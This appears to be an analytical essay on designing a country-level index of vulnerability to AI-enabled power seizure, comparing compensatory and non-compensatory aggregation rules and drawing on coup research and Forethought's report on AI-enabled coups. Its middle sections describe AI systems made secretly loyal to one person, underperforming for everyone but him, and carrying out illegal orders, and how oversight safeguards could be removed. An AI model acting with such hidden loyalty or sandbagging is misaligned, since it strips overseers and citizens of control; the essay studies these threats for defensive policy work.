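# Can strong institutions offset concentrated control of AI in a country's vulnerability score?

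## The question and the terms it needs

A composite index combines several measurements of a country into one number, so that readers can rank countries or follow one country over time. The United Nations, for example, has produced the Human Development Index since 1990. Researchers have begun to build similar indices for a newer risk, that one person or a small group could use artificial intelligence to take control of a state. Such an index has to cover at least the strength of a country's institutions and the number of people who control its most capable AI. Its builder must then decide whether the formula lets a good score on institutions offset a bad score on control of AI. That choice commits the builder to a view on whether courts, parliaments and professional officers can stop someone who controls the AI.

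### How a composite index works

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a composite indicator as a set of individual indicators compiled into a single index on the basis of an underlying model. The model is the hard part, because the data do not determine how to combine a measure of court independence with a measure of armed drones. The builder must first assume how the two interact, and the formula follows from that assumption.

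The components are the separate conditions that the builder wants to capture. A component for institutions can draw on abundant data. The research project behind V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) measures more than 600 attributes of democracy, and its data cover 202 countries and territories. There is much less data on control of AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a figure from Tully and colleagues that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of business use of large language models through programming interfaces. This figure measures market share and doesn't show who could send orders to a country's armed systems.

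A market share and a rating of judicial independence are measured in different units, so the builder converts both to a common scale before adding them. One usual method, called min-max, takes a country's distance from the worst value in the sample and divides it by the distance between the worst and the best, which gives every country a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the component is the share of a country's most capable AI that a single organisation controls, and it runs from 100% in the worst country to 40% in the best. A country at 70% scores 0.5. If another country joins the index with a share of 20%, the first country's score drops to about 0.38, although its own share has not changed. This is harmless in a ranking but awkward for anyone who wants to argue that institutions stop helping below some critical score, because a fixed threshold requires a scale tied to something outside the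 sample. The OECD also lists a method that uses such a scale, called distance to a reference.

A protection score is a component on this 0-to-1 scale where high means safe. Vulnerability is 1 minus protection.

The score also needs weights, which set how much each component counts, and a rule for combining the components. According to the OECD, most builders of such scores weight every component equally. The OECD warns that equal weighting is still a choice of weights and may hide the lack of any empirical basis for choosing others. Caperna's *Aggregation methods*, for trainees at the Joint Research Centre, describes the ordinary average as the simplest and most common combining rule.

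### Seizure, centralization, force and constraint

Power seizure means that a person or small group takes control of a state by illegitimate means, either through a coup or because an incumbent dismantles the checks on the office. This is wider than the usual definition of a coup. Powell and Thyne, two political scientists who keep one of the standard datasets, count illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Their definition leaves out two cases that an index concerned with AI needs to cover. A president who shuts down parliament is already the sitting executive, and the head of an AI company who seizes power is not part of the state.

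The incumbent's route to seizing power usually begins with democratic backsliding, which Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, define as the gradual, piecemeal erosion of democracy under elected governments. They count twenty-five countries with at least one episode since 1990, only four of which have reversed the decline. Backsliding is a matter of degree and can happen without a power seizure. The term "power seizure" applies once the incumbent has disabled the checks that could have removed or restrained him.

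AI centralization is the degree to which few people control a country's most capable AI systems, including those that direct force. It depends on how many organisations run such systems and how many people inside each can give the orders. Market shares cover only the number of organisations, so a country with five AI suppliers, each controlled by one executive, is more centralized than its market statistics suggest. The corresponding protection score is dispersion of AI control, which is high when many people share control. High dispersion protects against seizure but may create other problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the more widely powerful capabilities spread, the more doubtful it becomes that anyone can monitor and govern them.

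Automated force covers weapons, robots and security systems that can coerce people without soldiers or police agreeing to each act. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify, because its pilot can refuse to fire. Subordinates' agreement matters because dictators have always depended on police officers, censors and bureaucrats whom they could not fully trust. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* says AI might reduce that dependence by monitoring subordinates more closely or by replacing them. It adds that AI systems still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists. Automation therefore reduces the number of people who can refuse, but for now some remain.

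A country can have centralized AI without automated force, or automated force without centralized AI. One company might supply all of a country's AI while its soldiers are all human, or a heavily automated army might answer to dozens of independent commanders. The worry behind the index is greatest when a country has both.

Institutional constraints are courts, legislatures, elections, a free press and professional forces, to the extent that they can stop someone trying to seize power. A court that issues excellent judgments adds nothing to this component if the executive ignores them, even if the court scores well on a general measure of the rule of law. Command-chain controls are limits built into the control of automated force itself, including two-person authorization, several independent suppliers, and independent audit. For example, a statute that requires two signatures before an armed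 system may act on home soil is an institutional constraint, while a lock that keeps the system from acting without both signatures is a command-chain control, which works even when nobody is enforcing the statute.

### Two invented countries

Take two countries and score each on two components with equal weights.

| | Institutions | Dispersion of AI control | Average protection | Vulnerability |
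|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Country A is an old democracy with independent courts and a professional army, but a handful of people control nearly all its advanced AI. Country B scores in the middle on every component. Averaging the components gives both countries the same vulnerability score. Whether they should score the same depends on how far a strong component can make up for a weak one, a property of the index called compensation.

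If strong institutions fully offset concentrated control of AI, the table is right. Concentrated control would then be dangerous only where nobody can hold the controllers accountable, and in Country A judges, legislators and voters can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives this view some support by saying that the consequences of concentration depend on accountability, contestable decisions and institutional constraints. But that could mean institutions offset any amount of concentration or only a moderate amount.

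If institutions partly compensate, Country A is more vulnerable than Country B, but less vulnerable than its AI score alone would imply. Its vulnerability is between 0.5 and 0.9. Good courts still reduce vulnerability, but by less as the imbalance grows.

The remaining answer is that institutions do not compensate at all once control of automated force passes a critical level. Below that level, an order to arrest the opposition has to go through people, who can refuse it, leak it or take it to a judge. Above it, machines can hold the capital on their own, and nobody is left to enforce a court ruling. If Country A is past that level, its vulnerability is about 0.9, and raising its institutions score from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 would not lower it.

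This last answer does not imply that dispersed AI can make up for weak institutions, because seizing a state does not require advanced AI. AFP's *Africa coups* (2025) counts ten successful coups on the continent in five years, and soldiers led the recent events it describes. In November 2025, a group of officers in Guinea-Bissau announced that they had taken full control. Eleven days later, soldiers in Benin claimed to have ousted the president, while his entourage insisted that the army was regaining the upper hand. Anyone building a score that stops strong institutions from offsetting centralized AI therefore has to ask whether it should still let dispersed AI offset weak institutions.

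### What the choice does to the rating

With two components, the average puts Country A in the middle of the scale. Real indices have more components, and most of what political scientists know how to measure is institutional. Suppose the builder enters courts, legislature, elections, press and armed forces as five separate components, each at 0.9 in Country A, and adds dispersion of AI control as a sixth at 0.1. The equal-weight average is now 0.77, and vulnerability falls to 0.23. Country B, at 0.5 on everything, stays at 0.5. Country A, an old democracy with highly centralized AI, now ranks among the safe countries. It would stay there even if dispersion fell from 0.1 to 0, because that would lower the average by less than 0.02. Under a rule that allows no compensation past the critical level, the same six scores would place Country A among the most exposed.

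A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for several suppliers of military AI, or a legislator deciding whether to demand an audit, would read those two ratings very differently. Few such readers will check which rule produced the rating. The OECD concedes that users easily and often misinterpret composite indexes because they cannot see how the indexes were built, and its handbook lists hiding serious failings among the standard drawbacks. The problem already arises in this subject. Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues use a simple average for their pilot index in *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, and they acknowledge that this assumes strong components can make up for weak ones.

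An invented example about wellbeing and the environment in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) shows how much the choice of rule can change a ranking. A country with high income and almost no environmental performance ranks first when the index is built with principal components analysis, a statistical technique that derives weights from correlations. It ranks last or nearly last under most methods that don't let a high score in one area offset a low score in another. The data were designed to contain strong trade-offs, so the difference may be smaller in real data.

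A strict rule that allows no compensation can also mislead, because it would give Country A the same poor rating as a dictatorship with equally centralized AI. If A's courts and officers would stop a seizure, that rating is a false alarm, and it draws attention away from the countries that most need help.

### Weight and compensation are different questions

People who think an index understates the importance of AI tend to ask for a larger weight on it, which changes the scores but doesn't settle whether institutions can offset concentrated control. Suppose dispersion of AI control has a weight of 0.7 in the two-country example and institutions have 0.3. Country A's protection falls to 0.34, and its vulnerability rises to 0.66, well above B's. A Country C that scores 0.3 on both components has a protection of 0.30. Country A is still less vulnerable than C, despite its more concentrated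 control of AI, entirely because its institutions are stronger. The larger weight makes the offset harder, since a loss of 0.03 on dispersion now takes a gain of 0.07 on institutions to repair, but some offset remains possible at any weight on dispersion below 1.

According to the OECD handbook, the weights in an average act as rates of exchange that let a surplus in one dimension offset a deficit in another, though people usually think of them as measures of importance. If weights are to express importance, the handbook advises using a method that does not allow this compensation. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which borrows the distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory methods from decision theory to score AI systems, explains that in a non-compensatory method, poor performance on any critical dimension limits the overall outcome.

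Caperna's slides illustrate this with food. One dish scores 1 for safety and 10 for taste, and another scores 5 for both. The dish that may poison the guest has the higher average, 5.5 against 5.0. Doubling the weight on safety reverses the ranking (4.0 against 5.0), but the unsafe dish would still beat one that scored 3 for both. Most diners would say that taste should not count until the food is safe to eat.

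A component can also have little weight and still allow no offset. In a British driving test, a candidate can pass with up to fifteen minor faults but fails with a single serious one. Similarly, AI centralization could count for little in an index's total over most of its range but rule out a good rating beyond a certain point. Two experts who disagree about Country A may therefore disagree about how much AI centralization matters or about whether anything can make up for it, and evidence on one question may not bear on the other.

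### Evidence without a case

Index builders would ordinarily test their rule by comparing its ratings with what later happened. For conventional coups, they could use the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, which lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 were failed attempts and 281 never got beyond conspiracy. No seizure of power by means of AI had been reported in the news by late November 2026. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the report that did most to set out the danger, judged the AI of its day too limited to give significant help with a coup. Some doubt that the more dramatic versions will ever happen. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people suggest, though it is about AI that acts against its makers, which is a different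 threat from a person seizing power with loyal machines.

Because there are no cases, a regression cannot estimate how much institutional strength it takes to offset a given concentration of AI, or the level at which the offset fails. The evidence has to be indirect, drawn from how earlier seizures succeeded, what stopped the ones that failed, and how much of the soldiers' work in them a machine could now do.

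## Theories of how seizures succeed

Strong courts protect a country against a seizure of power only if the person attempting it has to get past them. If another route to power is available, a formula that adds the courts' strength to the protection score makes the country look safer than it is. An index builder therefore needs to identify the routes to power, and the obstacles on each, before choosing a formula.

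### Barriers and ways round them

Economists faced a similar problem when they studied public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit a whole community no matter who pays for them. They had traditionally assumed that the community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets the largest, because a single success is enough for everyone. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the distinction to computer security and explained it with city walls. A city with one wall of uneven height is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, while the safety of a city with several walls, one behind the other, depends only on the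 highest wall.

A pathway is one complete route to seizing a state. Someone following a pathway must overcome the barrier at every step, so the strongest barrier determines how well the country is protected against that pathway. But they need to complete only one pathway, so the country is as exposed as its weakest pathway.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gave security engineers a way to draw such layouts. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches below it are either alternatives, any of which is enough, or steps that are all required. In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly beforehand. He can learn the combination by eavesdropping only if the owner says it aloud while he is listening.

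Here is a small tree for Country A, the old democracy from the earlier example, if it had automated much of its army. The numbers are invented protection scores, where 0.9 means a step is very hard to complete.

- Goal: one person controls the state. Either pathway is enough.
  - With soldiers, he must reach a post that commands troops (0.3) and get enough of them to obey (0.9).
  - With machines, he must gain sole command of enough automated force (0.1) and keep the human units from intervening (0.4).

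Country A's strongest barrier is 0.9 on the soldiers' pathway and 0.4 on the machines' pathway. A plotter picks the easier pathway, so the country's protection is 0.4. If better training raises the soldiers' barrier from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0, protection is still 0.4. If the country fits the machines with a two-person lock worth 0.8, protection doubles. Schneier found the same pattern in an email encryption program whose users worried about key length. Doubling the length achieves little, because an attacker can record the user's keystrokes instead.

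Whether strong institutions offset concentrated control of AI depends on whether a seizure of power by automated force still needs the cooperation of people who can stop it. In the earlier table, Country A scores 0.9 for institutions and 0.1 for dispersion of AI control, an average of 0.5. If the seizer has to defeat the institutions and also gain control of the AI, the stronger barrier determines the country's protection, which is 0.9, and the average is far too low. If he can take power through the AI without facing the institutions, protection is 0.1, and the average is too high.

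Counting only the strongest barrier suits obstacles that a person either can or can't overcome, such as a lock beyond his skill. In Schneier's attack trees, by contrast, the cost of several necessary steps is the sum of their costs, while the cost of a set of alternatives is that of the cheapest. *Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Mauw and Oostdijk, formalizes the method and lets the analyst use the hardest step when measuring skill and the total when measuring expense. Adding up the barriers within a pathway therefore makes sense if each one requires the plotter to spend more time or money or recruit more accomplices. Neither method adds barriers across pathways, since the attacker takes the easiest pathway. Cornes (2007) considers intermediate rules for "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, where the lowest or highest contribution matters most but the others still count. Someone building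 a vulnerability score who thinks that strong institutions partly offset concentrated control of AI needs a rule of that sort.

### Why refusal has protected states

On the soldiers' pathway, the main difficulty is getting the troops to obey. Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines how plotters do this, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to War on the Rocks' review of the book, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do, and rejects comparisons to a battle or a violent election. An officer who backs the losing side may lose his life, so he wants to join whichever side he expects the rest of the army to join.

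The plotters must therefore convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. It is largely a bluff, and it works better for generals than for sergeants, since Singh found a high correlation between the plotters' rank and their success.

Expectations can also protect a government. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived past attempts, everyone knows it is fairly strong. Officers may then stay out of any new plot, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects nobody else to join.

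The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions Singh's view that coups succeed or fail because of what officers expect one another to do. It points to a coup in his own book that collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than a failed bluff. On either account, the coup failed because particular people wouldn't go along with it. The dispute affects how far an index builder should trust a high institutions score, because loyalty learned over a career probably changes slowly, whereas expectations about other officers can change in an afternoon.

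An incumbent who wants to dismantle the checks on his office depends on other people too. Svolik (2012) divides a dictator's problems into threats from the masses he rules and threats from the elites he rules with. In an earlier model, in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), the dictator can use his position to gain power at the expense of his elite allies, who may deter him by threatening a coup. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) examine why some dictatorships have legislatures and parties, and argue that these institutions can share power only when the dictator's allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

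The same problem is more acute with armies. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that the commanders of a professional army can credibly promise to support a ruler who shares power with the officer corps, and credibly threaten to oust one who doesn't. A ruler who also fears the public needs a larger army to repress it, but the elites he adds to that army may stage a coup, as *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020) explains. Automated forces would free him from this dilemma because he could expand them without arming anyone who might turn on him.

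All of this theory is about dictatorships, and courts in a democracy have support that a dictator's legislature lacks, including from voters. But if Boix and Svolik's point applies even partly to democracies, institutional constraints depend in part on dispersed control of force, and averaging the two components ignores that dependence. Country A's score of 0.9 for its courts reflects how officials behaved when the government needed people to carry out its orders. Automation could remove some of the government's reason to obey the courts, but the score would not change until someone defied a ruling.

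### How AI could remove the people who refuse

In their Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence on other people. They assume AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, cyber offence and political strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They estimate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion such AI systems by 2030 if the systems matched the human brain's efficiency. Their argument doesn't depend on a dictatorship, a single AI company or AI escaping human control. Developers who learn to make AI serve a chosen goal could also make it serve a chosen person.

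Forethought's first risk factor is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group. Forethought expects pressure against this, especially in armed forces, but gives several reasons why leaders may get their way. The head of state is often the legal commander of the army, so a demand that its machines obey him sounds proper. There is no settled answer on what a machine should do when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. In a war scare, the army may also deploy the machines before checking them. In one of the report's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out his illegal orders.

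A secret loyalty is a hidden version of the same thing. A chief executive whose AI systems already do the company's research could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which would eventually run weapons. Forethought thinks good audits might catch this. It cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team without that access did not. Secret loyalties can mislead an index by making control look more dispersed than it is. A country with five suppliers of military AI scores well on dispersion even if all five design their products with one company's compromised systems.

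The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, arises when a few people can use AI far better than anyone else can. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, and thinks governments may merge those that remain. A developer that automated its own research might also get far ahead of its rivals. Forethought reports an estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements in the first four months of fully automated research would equal three years of progress at recent rates. Executives at the leading company could then keep the best systems to themselves, since they would no longer need human researchers. Forethought also reports evidence against its forecast of fewer developers. A dataset of the models that cost most to train includes four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after 2020.

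Each of these factors makes the others easier to bring about. An executive with openly loyal research systems can use them to plant secret loyalties. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal weapons into the army and which existing military systems would support a coup. Secretly loyal systems can underperform for everyone except their master, giving him exclusive access to their full capabilities. Forethought concludes that the danger is greater than if the factors were independent. A weighted average can't represent this because it subtracts the same amount for a bad score on one factor, however bad the others are.

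### Where the risk jumps and where it climbs

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and says AI could also help with conventional coups and democratic backsliding. Three of the four require an army that has already deployed autonomous systems. The fourth is a secret build-out, in which a company or an official uses AI to design and manufacture a private force before anyone notices. The report doesn't classify these pathways by the shape of the risk, so the middle column below is inferred from how each one works.

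| Pathway | How the risk grows | What institutions can do |
|---|---|---|
| One person commands the army's AI | Jumps once he commands enough of it | Fix the command rules before deployment |
| The army's AI is secretly loyal to an outsider | Jumps, with no outward sign | Demand audits and independent suppliers |
| Someone hacks the army's AI | Jumps if many systems share a flaw | Require strong security in advance |
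| Someone builds an automated force in secret | Jumps, even if the army has no AI | Oversee weapons research and factories |
| A head of state uses AI to dismantle the checks on him | Climbs step by step | Resist each step, with less strength each time |

Forethought's report recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The word "enough" implies a threshold below which one person's control is tolerable, but the report gives no number.

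The passages on backsliding imply a gradual rise. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use more of them, for example by enforcing laws selectively against his opponents. Replacing civil servants with loyal AI, one office at a time, removes people who might refuse orders or blow the whistle. If governments come to depend on revenue from AI companies, as some depend on oil, leaders have less reason to keep citizens prosperous. Better courts would presumably help against all of this, but less so as the leader gains power.

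Estimated risk also rises gradually when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose experts agree that a coup becomes possible once one person commands a certain share of the army's force, but think that share is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%. Within that range, each additional percentage point under one person's command adds five percentage points to the chance that a coup is possible. This may be why Forethought can warn about thresholds and still say that marginal improvements in safeguards would notably reduce the risk. Someone building a vulnerability score might reasonably use a smooth but steep penalty even if they believe the actual danger jumps at a threshold.

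Forethought argues that the critical share could be small and that controlling a fraction of the military might be enough, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the others from intervening. It cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey in 1967 and only ten in Ghana in 1981. Ten soldiers cannot have overpowered Ghana's armed forces, and on Singh's account they didn't need to. These cases are good evidence that plotters need very little force when everybody else stands aside, but much weaker evidence about how many machines it would take to beat an army that is willing to fight.

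Automated force might help on both counts. Forethought suggests that a leader could use his control over military AI to stop it from opposing a coup, even if he couldn't make it carry one out. If officers relied on one AI adviser, someone who controlled it could use every copy to tell them simultaneously that the coup had already won. This would be a much more effective way to carry out the bluff Singh describes, and it wouldn't require armed robots.

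The critical share of automated force therefore probably varies from country to country. A plotter needs enough machines to defeat the officers if they expect one another to resist, but very few if they expect one another to wait and see. Strong institutions can raise the threshold by leading officers to expect resistance, but a large enough automated force could still succeed, and how much institutions raise the threshold is unknown.

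### The case for letting institutions count

Institutions also help determine who controls AI, which the theory so far has taken as given. Legislatures pay for weapons and can write conditions into the contracts, ministries choose suppliers, and auditors and courts can inspect what the army bought. Strong institutions may therefore prevent one person from ever gaining command of a country's automated force.

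Forethought's own remedies rely on this. Its report recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers whose models come from different AI projects, since contractors using one company's models would share any secret loyalties built into them. It also proposes two designs for the chain of command. In one, junior officers each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general needs their cooperation to move a large force. In the other, a large force acts as a unit, but several people must approve its orders, with more approvals for larger changes of objective and possibly a court that can veto unlawful orders. The report also suggests hard-coded off-switches and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on the country's own citizens. In the terms used here, these are mostly command-chain controls, and the two command designs would put people who can refuse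 orders back into a system that no longer needs soldiers.

A single safeguard would leave other pathways open. For example, even an excellent command rule for military robots would not prevent a seizure that relies on a secret factory. In Mauw and Oostdijk's calculations, a defender can stop an attack by blocking the step that is cheapest to block, but must do this for every attack and pay the combined cost.

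If institutions work by preventing centralization, though, their effect should already appear in the dispersion score. Country A's institutions score 0.9, but its dispersion of AI control scores 0.1, so the institutions either failed to prevent the concentration or haven't tried yet. The formula shouldn't credit them for prevention that didn't happen. Their strength is a good reason to expect Country A's dispersion to improve, but that matters much more for a forecast of its vulnerability in five years than for a rating of its vulnerability today. The formula could credit institutions today for their ability to resist a seizure, if a seizure would still have to go through them.

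Rivals, such as other commanders with weapons or other companies with AI, may also deter someone from attempting a seizure. Varian's paper includes a small model of a defender and an attacker that shows how this deterrence could work or fail. The chance that the defence holds depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. Each unit of effort costs the defender *c* and the attacker *d*. Success is worth *v* to the defender and *w* to the attacker. If *c/v* is smaller than *d/w*, the attacker makes no effort and the defender makes just enough to deter him. If it is larger, the defender makes as much effort as he can and the attacker keeps trying.

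Suppose that *c/v* is 0.2. A seizer who has to win over thousands of soldiers might have a *d/w* of 0.5, so he doesn't attack. If machines lower it to 0.3, he still doesn't, but at 0.19 he does. In this model the chance of success changes smoothly with effort, but behaviour changes abruptly when *d/w* falls below *c/v*. Institutions that make a seizure harder fully offset the effect of the machines as long as they keep *d/w* above that threshold, but not once it falls below. The model has only two players, who know each other's costs, and Varian built it for computer systems. Real plotters misjudge their chances, which would make the threshold less sharp. The model does show that deterrence, often a reason for optimism, is compatible with a threshold rule.

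Automation may also remain partial. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious, but also expects competition between states to hurry them. Steckler's doubts about how easily anyone could seize hard power apply to human plotters too. The few engineers an automated army still needs could refuse to help, but a plotter can vet, bribe or frighten twenty engineers more easily than twenty thousand soldiers.

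In a partly automated army, the larger protection comes from the remaining human units. As long as those units could defeat the machines, anyone trying to seize power has to win them over or bluff them, and professional officers and respected courts still make both difficult. There is therefore a strong case for letting such a country's institutions offset concentrated control of AI in its vulnerability score.

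### Removing the checks on the way

But someone trying to seize power won't leave these checks in place. Well before doing anything that looks like a coup, he can appoint a compliant auditor, call the two-person rule a danger in wartime, or merge the suppliers on grounds of national security. Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put his directives first. Officials resign and the press protests, but the judiciary, under pressure from him, lets the automation proceed. A good institutions score before the automation would have been weak evidence that the country would be safe later.

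An attack tree can't represent the order of a seizer's steps well. Mauw and Oostdijk define an attack as a collection of steps and deliberately leave out their order. A seizer who removes the audit before concentrating command faces a lower barrier at the second step than the tree shows.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but still recommends them for several reasons. Some would be hard for a leader to remove. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Other powerful people would lose out if transparency or shared decision-making ended, and could fight to keep them. Safeguards that barely reduce productivity leave a leader with fewer excuses for scrapping them. Many potential seizers may be opportunists who would act if they already commanded enough machines but wouldn't spend years working towards that position.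 Forethought adds that hardly anyone knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have an interest in agreeing on protections now.

The point about opportunists seems the most valuable, because a safeguard that a determined leader could dismantle would still stop someone who never tries to dismantle it. Its value depends on how many would-be seizers are opportunists, and Forethought expressly makes no claim about how common would-be seizers are. The claim about terms of service is weaker, because it holds only while the supplier is in a position to refuse, and a government that has taken over the country's AI development is its own supplier. Resistance from other powerful people has the same limit as the courts, since it works only while those people control something the leader needs.

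Timing therefore matters a great deal. If a legislature adopts a multiple-signature requirement before the army buys its first autonomous weapons, it can rely on soldiers to back it up if the president objects. If it waits until those weapons make up most of the army and the president alone controls them, it will need his consent to adopt the requirement.

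## The mathematics of compensation

An index that adds up weighted scores gives a legislature the same credit whether it has the support of soldiers or needs the president's consent for every new safeguard. This is because a weight in a sum sets a fixed rate at which one score offsets another, although most people choose weights to show how important each score is.

### Weights as prices

When the score is a weighted sum, a one-point fall in the dispersion of AI control can be offset by a rise in institutions equal to the weight on dispersion divided by the weight on institutions. The required rise is the same whatever the starting levels of dispersion and institutions. The same improvement in the courts therefore makes up for a lost point of dispersion both in a country where control of AI is widely spread and in one where a single person is about to gain sole command.

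*Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from the Technology Achievement Index, which the United Nations published in 2001. With equal weights, a 2% rise in a country's electricity consumption could fully offset a 2% fall in its patents.

A component's effect on the final ranking also depends on how much countries differ on it. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo measure a component's importance by how much the variance of the final score would be expected to fall if that component were held fixed. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, they found that employers' opinions had a weight of 10% but 24% of the measured importance, while the ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20% and only 9% of the importance.

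An AI index could easily have a worse mismatch between a component's weight and its influence. If a handful of companies supply the most capable AI to most of the world, nearly every country will have a similar dispersion score. That score will then hardly affect the ranking, even with a large weight. Min-max scaling would not prevent this, because two or three unusual countries could occupy the top of the scale while the rest bunch near the bottom.

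### The objection to adding

*Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (Munda and Nardo, 2009) starts from the axioms behind the usual index formula and proposes a different kind of rule. *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) summarizes the debate and says that index builders should avoid sums if they want the weights to express importance or if the components fail a condition called preferential independence.

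Preferential independence means that the rate at which two components trade off against each other doesn't depend on the level of any third. Nardo and colleagues use air pollution as an example where this fails. In laboratory experiments, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together damaged plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. There is no fixed trade-off rate between two of these gases, because the harm from one depends on how much of the others is in the air.

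The condition probably fails for power seizure too. Suppose the index had a third component, the share of the army that still consists of people. When most of the army is human, ten more points on institutions may protect a country better than ten more points on dispersion, since officers who trust the courts can refuse an illegal order. When most of the army is machines, the ten points on dispersion protect it better. Because the better improvement depends on the third component, no single set of weights on the three scores can describe the country correctly in both cases.

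This objection also applies to products. Nardo and colleagues note that multiplying components requires the same absence of interaction as adding them. Replacing an average with a product therefore changes how much dispersion among the components affects the score, but that effect still doesn't depend on automation.

### Comparing countries in pairs

The alternative in this literature goes back to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. The builder compares every pair of countries on each component. The country with the higher score receives the component's entire weight, and a tie splits the weight. For every possible ordering of the countries, the builder then adds up the weight that supports each pairwise ranking in it, and chooses the ordering with the highest total. Weights now express importance, because a big lead counts for no more than a narrow one and points on one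 component can't be traded for points on another.

This rule does not stop strong courts from offsetting concentrated control of AI. On the six-component index described earlier, Country A scores 0.9 on the five institutional components and 0.1 on dispersion, while Country B scores 0.5 on everything. With equal weights, A wins five of the six comparisons and ranks above B. Under the rule, the size of an advantage cannot compensate for a weakness, but the number of advantages can. The rule assumes that a country is safer if it does better on more components, by whatever margin.

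With only two components, the heavier one alone determines the ranking. If dispersion has 51% of the weight, Country A ranks last, below Country C, which scores 0.3 on both components, but if dispersion has 49%, A ranks first.

The method also ranks countries without scoring them. Country A could double its dispersion from 0.1 to 0.2, for example by paying for a second supplier of military AI, and keep the same rank. Adding a country to the list can change the order of those already on it. The number of possible orderings to search also grows quickly as countries are added. Nardo and colleagues work through five countries, which have 120 possible orderings, and three of these tie for first place. Ten countries have more than 3.6 million possible orderings.

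Some members of this family address the five-wins problem with a veto threshold. According to Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, methods such as ELECTRE avoid compensation because they use a veto and rely on order instead of size. Under the veto, one country cannot rank above another if it trails by more than a set margin on any component. With a margin of 0.3, Country A can no longer outrank B, because it trails by 0.4 on dispersion. B doesn't outrank A either, because it won only one of the six comparisons. The two countries are therefore incomparable, which may be accurate but is awkward to publish.

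Using a veto means treating some deficits as too large for any strengths to offset. Someone has to choose and defend the threshold. If B's lead on dispersion were 0.29, the veto would no longer apply and A would rank above B again.

Such a veto is also relative. If every country had a dispersion score of 0.1, none would trail any other, and the veto would never apply. Most people have in mind an absolute rule, under which a country with dispersion below some fixed level can't receive a good rating. A builder can get this by comparing each country with an imaginary one at the lowest acceptable level on every component, but this also produces a pass or fail rather than a score.

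### The power mean

A single family of formulas covers the ground between full compensation and none, and keeps the score. For two components with weights that sum to one, the power mean is

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

where x₁ and x₂ are the protection scores. Raise each score to the power p, take the weighted average, then undo the power. When p is 1 nothing happens to the scores and the result is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula breaks down, but its limit is the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted scores is the square root of their product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p heads towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum, which is the weakest-link rule.

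Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, interpret the parameter through an idea from economics, the elasticity of substitution. It measures how readily one component can stand in for another, and for the power mean it equals 1/(1−p). They also derive the price of one component in terms of the other. For an index of institutions and dispersion, a small gain in dispersion is worth

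(weight on dispersion ÷ weight on institutions) × (institutions ÷ dispersion)^(1−p)

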